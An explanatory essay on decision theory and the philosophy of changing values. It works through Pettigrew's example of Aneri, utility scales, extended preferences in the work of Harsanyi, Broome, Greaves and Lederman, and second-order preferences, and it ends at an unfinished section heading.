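# Rational preferences over one's own future identities and values

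## Preferences, utility and the problem of a changing self

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given the agent's beliefs and values. People can often foresee that a choice will change what they value, and then it is unclear which values they should use to make it. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the difficulty with Aneri, who has been offered both a place on a police training programme and a post as a conservation officer with her local council. Aneri values conformity a little more than self-direction, meaning independence in thought and action. Conservation work leaves some room for self-direction and police work leaves very little, so with her present values she would find police work frustrating. But she knows that people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. If she trains for the police, she will probably come to value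 conformity much more, and the work will stop frustrating her. Pettigrew also supposes that police work would suit those later values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones.

It is unclear whether police training changes people's values in this way. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014), in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited the new setting early on, which suggests that people choose settings that fit them. Values shifted towards the setting most clearly among the migrants, whose work, home, language and social circle changed together. Bardi and colleagues also point out that a police officer who likes to think independently can do so through hobbies, and so keep the value. Aneri's change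 of values is therefore an assumption of the example rather than a prediction about police recruits. The problem arises as long as some choices change some people's values. Pettigrew also mentions becoming a parent and moving to a new country, which seem more likely to do so.

### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference is a comparative attitude in which an agent ranks one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from beliefs about matters of fact, from impersonal claims that one thing is better than another, and from attitudes such as desire that concern a single thing. Theorists usually add two requirements. Transitivity means that an agent who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C. Completeness means that, for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or ranks them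 equally. Philosophers dispute both requirements, but completeness is more doubtful than transitivity for changing selves, because it is far from obvious that anyone has a settled ranking of possible lives lived with different values.

A utility function assigns numbers that represent an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for things the agent ranks higher. Most choices also involve uncertainty, and there the standard theory uses expected utility. For each option, the agent takes every outcome that might follow, multiplies its utility by the probability of that outcome if she picks the option, and adds up the results:

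EU(option) = sum over outcomes of [probability of the outcome, given the option × utility of the outcome]

A rational agent, on this theory, picks an option whose expected utility is at least as high as that of any other.

Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, showed how to derive utilities from an agent's preferences between gambles. For example, Aneri might, with her current values, rank conservation work above a library job and the library job above police work. We can assign conservation work a utility of 8 and police work a utility of 3. The library job's utility then depends on which gamble between conservation and police work she likes exactly as much as having the library job for certain. If that gamble offers a 40% chance of conservation work and a 60% chance of police work, the library job has a utility of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.

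Nothing forced the choice of 8 and 3 at the start. Any two numbers would have done, as long as the better job got the higher one. Doubling every utility and adding 1 gives a second set that represents the same preferences:

| Job | Utility | Utility doubled, plus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 8 | 17 |
| Library | 5 | 11 |
| Police | 3 | 7 |

The order is the same, and the gamble is still exactly as good as the library job, since 0.4 × 17 + 0.6 × 7 = 11. In both columns, the step from the library job to conservation work is one and a half times the step from police work to the library job. The ratios between the utilities themselves differ. Conservation work has about 2.7 times the utility of police work in one column and about 2.4 times in the other, so neither figure is meaningful. Pettigrew compares this with temperature. Bristol at 20°C might seem twice as hot as Irkutsk at 10°C,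 but in Fahrenheit the same readings are 68 and 50. Only the zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, but that is enough to cause problems when two sets of values are involved.

### Attitudes and patterns of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On this view, saying that Aneri prefers conservation work means only that she takes it when she could have had the police place. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, partly because a preference that merely redescribes behaviour cannot explain it. People also have preferences between things they never choose between, such as the possible outcomes of a lottery.

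The mental sense is the one needed for questions about future selves, because few people ever face a straight choice between two sets of values. A person can still rank them. (A preference that an observer attributes to someone solely on the evidence of choices is a revealed preference, and economists have built models of changing selves on that basis as well.)

Whether Aneri has a special problem at all depends on this distinction. Pettigrew credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing the objection that Aneri's present utilities already cover everything she cares about, including how much consideration she wants to give to her later values, so she should maximise expected utility in the ordinary way. Pettigrew grants the objection if preferences come first and utilities only summarise them. He takes the opposite view, that utilities measure real strengths of desire, which show up in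 how disappointed people are when they miss out and how much risk they will take to get what they want. Aneri has one set of such desires now and may have another after training, and she still has to settle how the two should bear on her decision.

Pettigrew's reply is persuasive, but it may concede more than it has to. Even someone who thinks preferences come first can wonder how much weight to give her later values. Telling her that her preferences will contain the answer once she has formed them does not help her.

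### Aneri's two sets of values

In this debate, a self is a person or other agent at one time or during one period, with the values held then. Calling these selves does not imply that they are separate persons. Pettigrew compares a person to the University of Bristol, which is a single institution that existed in both 1925 and 2018, but also consists of the individuals who have belonged to it over the years. Aneri's current values are those she holds when she makes the choice.

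The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. If Aneri takes the conservation job, her values don't change, so the upper row describes her both now and later.

| | Conservation work | Police work |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | 8 | 3 |
| Values after police training | 4 | 9 |

Conservation work is clearly better by her current values (upper row), 8 to 3, and police work is clearly better by her later values (lower row), 9 to 4. A problem arises if we judge each job by the values she would hold while doing it. She would have her current values in the conservation job, which scores 8 by those values, and her later values in the police job, which scores 9 by those. Police work then seems slightly better, even though she now thinks it much worse.

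The word "seems" is needed because the 8 and the 9 come from different utility functions, each with its own arbitrary zero and unit. Subtracting 2 from both numbers in the lower row gives police-trained Aneri a utility of 2 for conservation work and 7 for police work, without changing her preferences. But it flips the comparison between the jobs, which is now 8 for conservation against 7 for police. Unlike comparisons within a row, comparisons across rows are meaningless until both selves' utilities are on a common scale. Whether such a scale exists is disputed.

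It is sometimes clearly right to judge each option by the values one will hold at the time. Pettigrew imagines that a friend offers on Monday to bring him ice cream on Friday. He enjoys lemon sorbet more at the start of the week and dark chocolate more at the end, so he should ask for chocolate, whatever he fancies on Monday. Here one can say that he values the pleasure of eating all week, and that only the flavour that provides it changes.

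It is harder to find something that Aneri values throughout in the same way, unless it is getting whatever she prefers. Pettigrew objects that if this is what counts, she would have to accept any change in her values, however drastic, provided the resulting self was better satisfied. He doubts that someone so ready to give up her values really held them. He also objects to the opposite policy, which he describes as a tyranny of the current self, because a person who followed it could never abandon her present values unless doing so served those same values. His own proposal lies between the two and uses a weighted average of the utilities of a person's different selves.

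### From fixed preferences to three questions

Decision theorists could long avoid the problem of a changing self because, as Strohmaier and Messerli recount, they mostly assumed that an agent's preferences are static. They did allow new information to change which option an agent prefers. Someone who learns that the lottery ticket in their left hand has won will start to prefer it to the one in their right, but they wanted a winning ticket all along. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker tried to explain apparent changes of taste in a similar way. On their account, followers of fashion always want social distinction, but the clothes that provide it change.

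Other researchers have modelled changes in preferences directly. In Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod's 1984 model, an agent adopts a policy, observes the results and revises its preferences when the results surprise it. Sven Ove Hansson later worked out a logic for how the rest of a preference ranking should shift when one preference changes, so that the whole stays consistent and as close as possible to the original. Such work describes or constrains how preferences change. Aneri already knows how hers will change. Her difficulty is how to choose in light of that, which involves three questions that are easy to confuse.

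One question is what it means to prefer being a self with other values. The 9 in the table is how highly police-trained Aneri would rate police work, and the 8 is how highly Aneri in the conservation job would rate conservation work. Neither is a ranking of one whole life, values included, against the other. If Aneri now thinks she would rather be the contented police officer, she is making a comparison that appears in neither row, and it is not obvious what she is comparing or from whose standpoint. She could make such a comparison without facing any decision, for instance by wishing that her upbringing had left her less attached to self-direction.

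A further question is whether rationality favours one's current values. By Aneri's current values, police training has a drawback beyond the dull work, because it would make her care less about what she cares about today. Perhaps a rational agent resists every such change, or perhaps she resists only those that are losses by her current values and may welcome the rest.

An agent may have to decide whether her present or future values should guide her choice even when nothing she does will affect what she comes to value. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to sign, but he expects that, whether or not he signs, he will prefer by retirement to leave the money to his children. Since Fernando cannot keep his present values, he need not ask whether he rationally ought to.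 He still has to decide whether the money should go where he wants it now or where he will want it then.

Two kinds of sameness over time are also easily confused when we talk about earlier and later selves. Numerical identity is being one and the same person. The officer who collects a police pension in thirty years will be Aneri, not somebody who took her place. Psychological connectedness is the degree to which memories, intentions, character and values carry over from one self to another. Training that overturned Aneri's values but left her memories intact would weaken the connectedness between her present and later selves, though she would still be numerically the same person. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that connectedness is what matters in many ethical questions, and Pettigrew builds on his work. If they are right, Aneri may reasonably care less about how things go for the police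 officer than for the conservation officer, although each would be her.

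## What it means to prefer being a different agent

Aneri might say that she would rather be the sort of person who values conformity. This would be a preference about her type, meaning the values she has and the way she chooses. How highly an agent rates its own life does not determine whether Aneri wants to be that agent. Her preference between types is therefore not just a preference for the type with the higher utility, even if somebody managed to put both selves on a common scale. The earlier scores of 9 for the police officer and 8 for the conservation officer would not, even then, imply that she prefers being the police officer.

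### Causes and objects of preference

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains what has gone wrong. An object of preference is something a person ranks. A cause of preference is something that makes her rank things as she does. Broome's example is a person who cares about comfort and excitement, and who comes to care more about comfort as she gets older. If c is the amount of comfort in her life, e the amount of excitement and t her age in years, this function represents her preferences:

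U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

At 20 she gives comfort a weight of 0.2 and excitement a weight of 0.8, and at 50 she weights them equally. The semicolon separates the objects of her preferences (comfort and excitement) from their cause (age). A different function does the job equally well:

V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

V is simply U multiplied by 100/t. At any given age that is a fixed positive number, so it cannot alter the order in which she ranks things. With natural logarithms, the two functions give these values for a comfortable life and an exciting one:

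| | Age 20 | Age 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable life (c = 60, e = 40), by U | 3.77 | 3.89 |
| Exciting life (c = 40, e = 60), by U | 4.01 | 3.89 |
| Comfortable life, by V | 18.85 | 7.78 |
| Exciting life, by V | 20.07 | 7.78 |

U and V represent the same preferences at each age. Under both, she prefers the exciting life at 20 and is indifferent at 50. But neither function contains any information about how she feels about her age. With a comfortable life, U rises from 3.77 at 20 to 3.89 at 50, while V falls from 18.85 to 7.78. If a higher number meant that she would prefer being that age, U would imply that she wants to be older and V that she wants to be younger.

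Aneri's case is more complicated because the job she is ranking would also shape how she ranks it. Broome covers this too, by supposing that comfort is addictive. The weight a person gives to comfort then depends on how much of it she has, and is 0.6 if she has 60 units and 0.4 if she has 40. Someone living the comfortable life then prefers the comfortable life, and someone living the exciting life prefers the exciting one. Scoring each life with the weights she would have while living it can't settle which is better, because the result depends on which utility function is used. By U, both lives score 3.93. By V, the comfortable life scores 6.55 and the exciting life 9.83. Yet U and V still represent the same preferences with the same causes, so neither comparison is meaningful. Comparing Aneri's 8 with her 9 is meaningless for the same reason.

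Economists have made it in print. In 1978 Menahem Yaari modelled addiction with a separate utility function for each time in a person's life, and assumed that a change is good for her if it raises her utility at some time and lowers it at none. Broome applies this to a drinker whose later utility is w₁w₂ + b₂, where w₁ is the whisky she drank earlier and w₂ and b₂ are the whisky and bread she has now. More whisky in the past raises this number, so it seems to have been good for her. But dividing the function by w₁ gives w₂ + b₂/w₁, which represents the same preferences between whisky and bread, and this number falls with every extra glass in the past. She may have no preference at all about how much she used to drink. (Yaari avoided the error in a later paper.)

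### Extended preferences

A preference for being one type rather than another must therefore be a separate attitude, whose objects include types. Economists began to study such attitudes for a different purpose. John Harsanyi in 1953, and later Kenneth Arrow, wanted to compare the well-being of different people using only preferences. Ordinary preferences do not seem to be enough for this, because Emily's ranking covers what is better for her and Faruk's covers what is better for him, but neither compares her situation with his. So Harsanyi appealed to extended preferences, which are preferences between living one life with one set of personal characteristics and living another life with another set.

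Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, give the example of Makena, who prefers meat for dinner, and Laurence, who prefers fish. Each may also have preferences among four further alternatives: being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat; being Makena and eating fish; being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating meat; and being Laurence and eating fish. If Makena would rather be herself eating meat than Laurence eating fish, her preference is partly about which person to be, unlike an ordinary preference about dinner.

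Greaves and Lederman think the evidence that people have extended preferences, which are preferences about being one agent rather than another, is about as good as the evidence that they have ordinary ones. "John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus" is normal English, and people seem to know what it means. Nobody can choose to be Queen Victoria, but people can prefer things they can't choose. Arrow gives the example of someone with an incurable illness who would prefer to be well. Whether any choice could show that a person has a particular extended preference is a separate question.

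### What such a preference is about

Read literally, Makena's preference concerns a situation in which she is identical to Laurence and eats fish. But Makena and Laurence are two people and could not have been one. Makena knows this, so if asked to rank the situation in which Makena is Laurence, she could reasonably answer that she can make no sense of it.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, makes a similar objection to Harsanyi, who asked people to compare lives by imagining themselves in other people's positions. Adler supposes that Sue Dean, born in 1980, has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. Sue could have been a man, a monarch or a playwright, but it is much less plausible that she could have been born in the first century BC. If she could not, she could not have been Mark Antony's lover either. Telling her to leave out whatever she could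 not have been would distort the comparison, because, as Greaves and Lederman note, such attributes may be part of what makes a life good or bad.

This difficulty is much less serious for a person's own later selves. Aneri could become a police officer who values conformity. Adler mentions the view that nobody could have had a radically different psychological history, but that view need not rule this out, because the officer's history would include everything that has happened to Aneri so far.

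Adler's own account replaces imagining oneself as someone else with sympathy, meaning care and concern for that person. When both lives belong to the same subject, an extended preference is the preference one would have if one cared only about that subject. Sue can prefer, for Cleopatra's sake and without imagining being her, that Cleopatra die of a snakebite rather than spend her life in a Roman prison. This doesn't work when the lives belong to two subjects, because nobody can care only about Maurice and only about Jean at the same time. For those cases, Adler instead uses a judgement about which of the two is better off.

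Greaves and Lederman reply that such a judgement is a belief, and that Harsanyi needed preferences. He wanted to explain facts about well-being, so he could not begin from beliefs about it. If preferring a life were only believing it to be better, and a life were better for a person because she prefers it, then it would be better because she believes it is. Perhaps being cool works like that, since it may be nothing more than other people thinking you cool, but well-being does not seem to.

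A simpler objection in Aneri's case is that she can judge that the police officer would be better off and still not want to be her. Adler worries about the reverse, that people may want to be someone for reasons unrelated to well-being. A person who thinks that wrongdoers should be punished might, on moral grounds, rather be a wrongdoer who goes to prison than one who gets away with it. This is a problem for a theory that infers well-being from extended preferences, but not if the aim is only to understand what Aneri prefers, because her reasons may well be moral ones. Adler's set-up also gives each subject one set of tastes across all the outcomes that a spectator compares. Aneri before and after training would therefore have to count as two subjects, and the account would give her a judgement instead of the preference she was looking for.

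In *Matthew D. Adler*, a review of Adler's book on well-being and fair distribution, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a version of the thought experiment that Adler rejects. He imagines Zelda, who has forgotten who she is and temporarily lost all her ordinary preferences in an attack of extreme amnesia. She will soon learn that she has been either Arthur, an Epicurean philosopher, or Bob, a Lutheran preacher, all along, and the question is which she would rather find out. Zelda does not have to imagine becoming someone else, because she only lacks knowledge of who she already is. The question makes sense if having the same body and brain is enough for being the same person.

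Voorhoeve is less confident about this on other views of identity. Behind this veil of ignorance, Zelda has no memories and no ordinary preferences, so she has very little psychological connectedness to either man. If connectedness is necessary for identity, she may be unable to suppose that she is Arthur. If it is instead what matters in survival, as Parfit held, she may have little self-interested reason to care which of them she is. Greaves and Lederman doubt that identity requires so much similarity. They also point out that Zelda can have preferences without knowing what they are, so taking away her knowledge need not make her so unlike the two men. Adler objects on different grounds, arguing that people need to know about themselves to form good preferences. Someone whose parents indoctrinated her should be able to take that into account, but the veil hides it from her.

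The amnesia is in any case a roundabout way to explain what extended preferences are. Zelda must keep hers behind the veil to have any basis for judging the two lives, so the story presupposes the attitude it was meant to explain. Greaves and Lederman add that no one needs to forget anything. It may be incoherent for Makena to believe that she will recover from an illness while knowing that she won't, but she can still prefer to recover. In the same way, she can prefer being Laurence while knowing that she is Makena.

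Their own account starts from a puzzle about belief. The philosopher John Perry described noticing in a supermarket that someone was spilling sugar, and only later realising that he was the one spilling it. Knowing that some shopper was making a mess did not lead him to straighten the sack in his trolley until he realised "I am making a mess." David Lewis gave the example of mad Heimson, who believes that he himself is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson isn't Hume and still be mistaken about which person he is.

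Centred worlds are one standard way to describe such beliefs. A centred world is a possible world together with a marked individual who stands for "me". Perry discovered that he was in a centred world where the marked individual is making a mess. Greaves and Lederman extend this approach to preferences, so that a person can rank centred worlds. Makena's extended preference is for the world in which she eats meat, with Makena marked, over the world in which Laurence eats fish, with Laurence marked. This preference doesn't involve the impossible proposition that Makena is Laurence. Her ordinary preference for meat is a special case in which Makena is marked in both alternatives.

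Preferences about fully described worlds may look circular, because a full description of a world includes everyone's preferences. Greaves and Lederman answer that standard models of belief have the same feature, since the possible worlds in them already specify what people believe. Adler raises a different worry about first-person readings. Sue knows that she is not Cleopatra, so she may only be able to treat "I am Cleopatra" as fiction, and people's preferences about fiction are peculiar. Sue might want to live contentedly as an accountant until she is 80, yet prefer, as a story, the life of an addict who is killed just as she resolves to give up drugs. But a patient can want a cure she knows she won't get without wanting it as a good story, and Makena's extended preferences can be like the patient's. Greaves and Lederman seem right that extended preferences make sense, but it doesn't follow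 that everyone has one about every pair of lives. Makena, for example, may have no view about being Laurence.

### Adding a time

To cover a person's own later selves, the centre needs a time as well as an individual. Greaves and Lederman mention this but leave it out of their model, where it would play no part. Suppose that Aneri is 25, that P is the world in which she trains for the police, and that C is the world in which she takes the conservation job. She can then make at least three different comparisons:

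- (P, Aneri, 25) with (C, Aneri, 25): which way she would like her life to go, seen from where she is now;
- (P, Aneri, 45) with (C, Aneri, 45): whether she would rather be the experienced police officer or the experienced conservation officer;
- (P, Aneri, 45) with (P, Aneri, 25): whether, if she trains, she would rather be the officer or the recruit.

The last comparison keeps the world and the person the same and changes only the time, so a ranking of worlds without centres could not express it. Aneri may also answer the first two differently. She might like the idea of being a contented police officer of 45 and still oppose the training, because at 25 she does not want to spend the next twenty years on work she finds worthless. It is easy to confuse preferring to be that officer with preferring to become her.

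Greaves and Lederman also suggest treating each stretch of a life with constant preferences as a separate individual, which they call a preference-slice. An extended preference could then rank Aneri's slices just as it ranks Makena and Laurence. They hoped this might help with a problem they regard as unsolved, which is how to assess a whole life by the person's preferences when those preferences change fundamentally. It would help only if extended preferences could yield comparisons that hold for everybody.

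### Harsanyi's argument for a single ranking

Nothing so far rules out Aneri and her later self ranking types differently. Harsanyi thought such differences are superficial. If he were right, there would be one ranking of types for everyone, and Aneri could consult it without favouring either set of values.

Harsanyi began from the fact that preferences have causes, such as genes and upbringing. The psychological laws linking these causes to preferences are the same for everyone, so two people with exactly the same causal history would have the same preferences. Suppose one person prefers an adventurous life with a taste for adventure, and another prefers a quiet life with a taste for quiet. According to Harsanyi, they appear to disagree only because the descriptions of the two lives leave out the causes that produced each taste. Once the descriptions include those causes, he thought, both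 people will rank the two lives in the same way. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm likewise proposed treating whatever makes people's preferences differ as part of what they have preferences about.

Broome's distinction shows why this does not work. One function can describe everyone's preferences if it includes all the causes, but it contains a separate ranking for each setting of those causes, just as the function for comfort and excitement contains a separate ranking for each age. The same factor can also appear in it twice. When someone who left school at 14 considers the life of a professor, a long education is part of that life. Her own short education helped to form her preferences about it, and describing the professor's schooling in more detail does not change that.

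Broome, for example, is an academic who values the chance of contributing to knowledge, and he prefers being an academic with an academic's characteristics to being a financial adviser with an adviser's. An adviser who values an opulent lifestyle would presumably have the opposite preference. Broome recognises that a financial adviser with all an adviser's characteristics would not miss academic life. But that is a fact about values he does not hold, and it gives him no reason to set aside his own. Kolm seems to assume that people can escape the influence of a cause of their preferences by thinking about it, which Broome calls a fantasy.

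Broome finds another argument mixed in with Harsanyi's. If I took on all of Bob's characteristics, nothing of my own personality would be left, so living Bob's life would be exactly as good for me as it is for Bob. The same is true for anyone else who took them on. Which life would be better is therefore the same for everyone, and if people prefer what would be better for them, they must all have the same extended preferences.

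Broome accepts everything up to the last step. A preference theorist could claim that a life is better for someone because she prefers it, but Bob can hardly be better off than Arthur because of a preference of mine. The theorist could instead claim that rational and well-informed people happen to prefer what is better. Broome finds this implausible too, since the academic and the adviser need not be irrational or misinformed. They give different weights to different goods, and Broome doubts that there is any fact about which of their lives is better. In *Extended preferences*, Broome (1998) argues that preferences cannot provide comparisons between people at all. Since Broome is sure that such comparisons are possible, he concludes that we must be able to learn about well-being from something other than preferences.

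These replies are convincing, and they apply to Aneri at two different ages as much as to two strangers. Different causes would act on her at 25 and at 45. Even if both selves considered the same two lives, with every influence on the values in those lives described, they could disagree about which to prefer.

### The trilemma for a combined ranking

If people's extended preferences really differ, a neutral ranking would have to combine them. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Lederman and Greaves (2017), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that a related problem arises here, and recommend giving up Arrow's condition that the collective ranking of two alternatives may depend only on how individuals rank those two.

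In their 2016 paper, Greaves and Lederman assume that a suitable method exists and raise a different objection, a trilemma for the theory that a person's well-being consists in getting what she prefers, once her preferences are self-interested, rational and well informed. Such a theory has to respect people's preferences about their own lives. If Olga values intellectual achievement above money and prefers academic work to banking, then academic work is better for her, while banking is better for Neil, who has the opposite values. It also seems that if everyone would rather live one life than another, the combined ranking should put the preferred life higher.

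These two requirements can conflict. Greaves and Lederman prove this in symbols, but an invented case makes it easier to follow. Suppose that Olga and Neil are the only people, and that besides disagreeing about careers they share an unusual opinion, namely that it is admirable to be a little detached from one's work. Each would therefore rather do a given job with the other's values than with the values that suit it. They rank the four possible lives like this:

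| Life, with that person's own values | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Being Neil and working as an academic | 1st | 3rd |
| Being Olga and working as an academic | 2nd | 4th |
| Being Olga and working as a banker | 3rd | 1st |
| Being Neil and working as a banker | 4th | 2nd |

The combined ranking must place being Olga the academic above being Olga the banker, because Olga prefers it for herself, and being Olga the banker above being Neil the banker, because both Olga and Neil rank it higher. It must also place being Neil the banker above being Neil the academic, because Neil prefers it for himself, and being Neil the academic above being Olga the academic, because both rank it higher. The combined ranking is therefore circular.

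The obvious solution is Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, which says that anyone who ranks two ways of being Neil must adopt Neil's own preference between them. This would rule out the table, since Olga would rather be Neil the academic than Neil the banker. Harsanyi thought the principle followed from consumer sovereignty, the idea that people's interests depend on their own preferences and not on what others think is good for them. But Quinn can be happy for Petra to order the meat she likes and still prefer that he eat fish if he were Petra, with her tastes. Olga may likewise think so little of a banker's values that she wants them frustrated if she ever comes to have them. If such preferences can be rational and well informed, as they seem to be, then the combined ranking cannot always respect people's preferences about their own lives, which is one horn of the trilemma.

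A theorist could avoid this problem by demanding more of rational, informed people. The theorist could assume that they know which lives are better, and never rank one life below another if it is in fact at least as good. Olga would then have to accept Neil's preferences about being Neil, because on this theory they settle what is better for him. But the theory has trouble comparing the lives of different people. Suppose two people's lives are alike except that one has had more education. If the lives are comparable, then one is at least as good as the other, and every rational, informed person must rank it at least as high. So if one such person thinks education makes a life worse and another thinks it makes a life better, the two lives are incomparable. A large country will nearly always contain such a pair, and the same holds for health, pleasure and achievement. Voorhoeve objects to Adler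 on similar grounds, because Adler counts one life as better than another only if all rational, informed extended preferences agree. An Epicurean ranks lives by their pleasure, while a follower of Luther may think that the point of life is suffering.

The remaining option is to require rational preferences to exactly match the facts about which lives are better. All rational people then have the same extended preferences, as Harsanyi wanted, and at least one of Olga and Neil must be irrational. But nobody can then work out what Robert would prefer under ideal conditions by looking at Robert alone, since his ideal preferences have to agree with Sarah's. They might have been different if Sarah had never existed, even if he doesn't care about her. The explanation is also circular. One life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and they are rational partly because they prefer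 the better life. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, when believing arithmetical truths is part of what makes them rational.

Greaves and Lederman find all three options unattractive and conclude that well-being comparisons need some other basis. The second option seems less bad for a person choosing between future selves than for a government that has to compare millions of people. There may be no neutral ranking of the academic's life and the adviser's, as Broome suspects, but someone who faces that choice can still go by her own preference.

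### Binmore's empathetic preferences

People could also come to share a way of ranking lives without any argument that rationality requires it. The economist Ken Binmore uses the term "empathetic preference" for preferences such as wanting to be Adam in one situation rather than Eve in another. The objects of these preferences are much the same as Harsanyi's, but Binmore gives a different explanation of how people come to agree. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore 2006) describes the standards people use to compare themselves with others as products of evolution whose function is to help people settle on a fair division without a fight.

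Binmore suspects that these standards began with food-sharing in families. Biologists expect an animal to care about its relatives in proportion to the genes they share, which for a full cousin gives one eighth of the weight it gives itself. People then learned to treat strangers as a kind of honorary relative, and it was culture that decided how close a relative each stranger should count as. Binmore represents the result by giving each person a social index. A division is fair when

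Adam's gain / Adam's index = Eve's gain / Eve's index

If Adam's index is 1 and Eve's is 2, a fair division that gives Adam 10 units gives Eve 20. Binmore argues that over time the indices will adjust until the fair division matches the one Adam and Eve would reach by bargaining face to face. If circumstances changed so that such a bargain would give them 15 units each, the indices would gradually become equal.

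Harsanyi's shared ranking was supposed to follow from laws of psychology and hold for everyone, whereas Binmore's standards are conventions that vary with context, change over time and depend on bargaining power. A society could agree completely on how to weigh Adam's gains against Eve's without having discovered anything about whose life is more worth wanting. Binmore's explanation also doesn't carry over easily to the selves of one person, because Aneri at 25 and Aneri at 45 can never bargain with each other. Aneri might absorb her society's opinion of police officers, but that would just be another cause of her preferences.

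### Preferring a type without a neutral standpoint

Aneri can therefore have a coherent preference between being the police officer and being the conservation officer, with the values that go with each. Suppose that at 25 she would rather be the conservation officer, but after training she would rather be the police officer. Neither self has to be mistaken. Each can understand the other's life and know that the other would be content with it, just as Broome understands the financial adviser.

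Some preferences of this kind are still mistaken. If Aneri wants to be a police officer only because she thinks the job is mostly car chases, better information should change her mind. Broome is also sure that some lives are objectively better than others, even if many pairs cannot be ranked. But there is no reason to expect that correcting such errors would always leave Aneri and her later self with the same ranking. Anyone who claims that one type of agent is preferable to another must therefore either appeal to a standard that does not depend on preferences or specify who prefers it. At 25, Aneri considers being the police officer using the values she has then, which may include opinions about which values are worth having.

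## Preferences about one's own preferences

Aneri might not think the values she has are the ones most worth having. She could value self-direction and still wish she cared about it less, perhaps because caring about it makes her miserable in most jobs. Philosophers call this wish a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have. An ordinary preference, such as hers for conservation work over police work, is a first-order preference. Second-order preferences seem like a promising way to choose between future selves, because Aneri could follow her own opinion without automatically favouring her current values.

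### An addict, a smoker and a ranking of rankings

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, but he always acts on the desire for the drug. Frankfurt contrasted this unwilling addict with a "wanton", who may feel just as torn but does not care which desire he acts on. Frankfurt thought that caring about this is part of what makes someone a person. He also used the idea to explain free will, which he thought the unwilling addict lacks because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by. This account does not settle whether it would be irrational for the addict to take the drug, given how much he wants it.

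The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey took up the idea in "Preference among Preferences" (1974), with a smoker who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Jeffrey let people rank any states of affairs that sentences can describe, including states of affairs in which they have certain preferences. The smoker then has two rankings:

- smoking above abstaining;
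- preferring to abstain above preferring to smoke.

Strict preference is asymmetric, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so nobody can rank A above B and also B above A. The smoker does not do this, because his two rankings compare different things.

The economist Amartya Sen wanted more than one ranking for a different reason. In a passage from "Rational Fools" (1977), which the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, Sen complains that economists expect a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks should be done and describe what she actually does. Someone with no use for these distinctions could choose consistently and still be "a bit of a fool". Sen proposed that a person can have several orderings of the same actions and can rank those orderings, for instance by how moral they are.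 Such a ranking gives more information than a single ideal would, since a selfish person who cannot become a saint may still be able to say which of the remaining ways of being less selfish is best.

### Having a preference, acting on it and approving of it

"I wish I wanted that" can express several attitudes. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug to understand his patients better, but does not want to act on the craving. The unwilling addict, by contrast, cares about which desire governs his actions, and Frankfurt called attitudes of that kind second-order volitions. Some formal work covers only attitudes close to the addict's. In *Preference over preferences*, for example, the economist Jun Hyun Ji uses "preferring a preference" to mean preferring to behave as if one held it, which excludes the doctor's attitude.

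Judging a preference to be good is different from wanting to have it. In 1980 the philosopher A. C. W. Bethel gave the example of a man who wants a Porsche and also wants to be rid of this desire. On reflection he may decide that the desire for the car is harmless, and that he ought to get rid of his wish to lose it instead, because that wish is spoiling his fun. His second-order desire then conflicts with his considered judgement. People can also mistake such a judgement for a second-order desire. A smoker who believes that a sensible person would want to give up may report that he would prefer to prefer abstaining, when he has no such preference.

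Someone's reasons for wanting a preference matter as well. Sen illustrated instrumental reasons with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects must each decide whether to confess. If both are selfish, each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Had both preferred to stay silent as long as the other did, and trusted each other, they could have avoided this. The outcome would have been better even by their selfish preferences. Each suspect therefore has a selfish reason to want them both to be less selfish. (Each would like it even more if only the other one changed.)

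Other reasons are not instrumental. Someone may want to enjoy serious music because that is the sort of person she would like to be, whether or not it makes her life go more smoothly. One way to tell the difference is to imagine getting all the benefits of the new preference without the preference. If a woman wants to like opera only so that she can spend time with friends who like it, she should stop wanting to like it once she finds other ways to spend time with them. If she still wants to like it, at least part of her reason is not instrumental.

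Wishes of the second sort are connected with what people identify with. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes two cases. A person may alternate between several roles or goals, each with its own preferences, and identify with some more than others. Or she may have one set of preferences that changes with experience, and may or may not identify with the changes. Frankfurt's addict is more like the first case, while Aneri's training would be an example of the second. Aneri could welcome her growing taste for conformity as a development of her character, or regard it as something the job had done to her.

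### Whether second-order preferences should win

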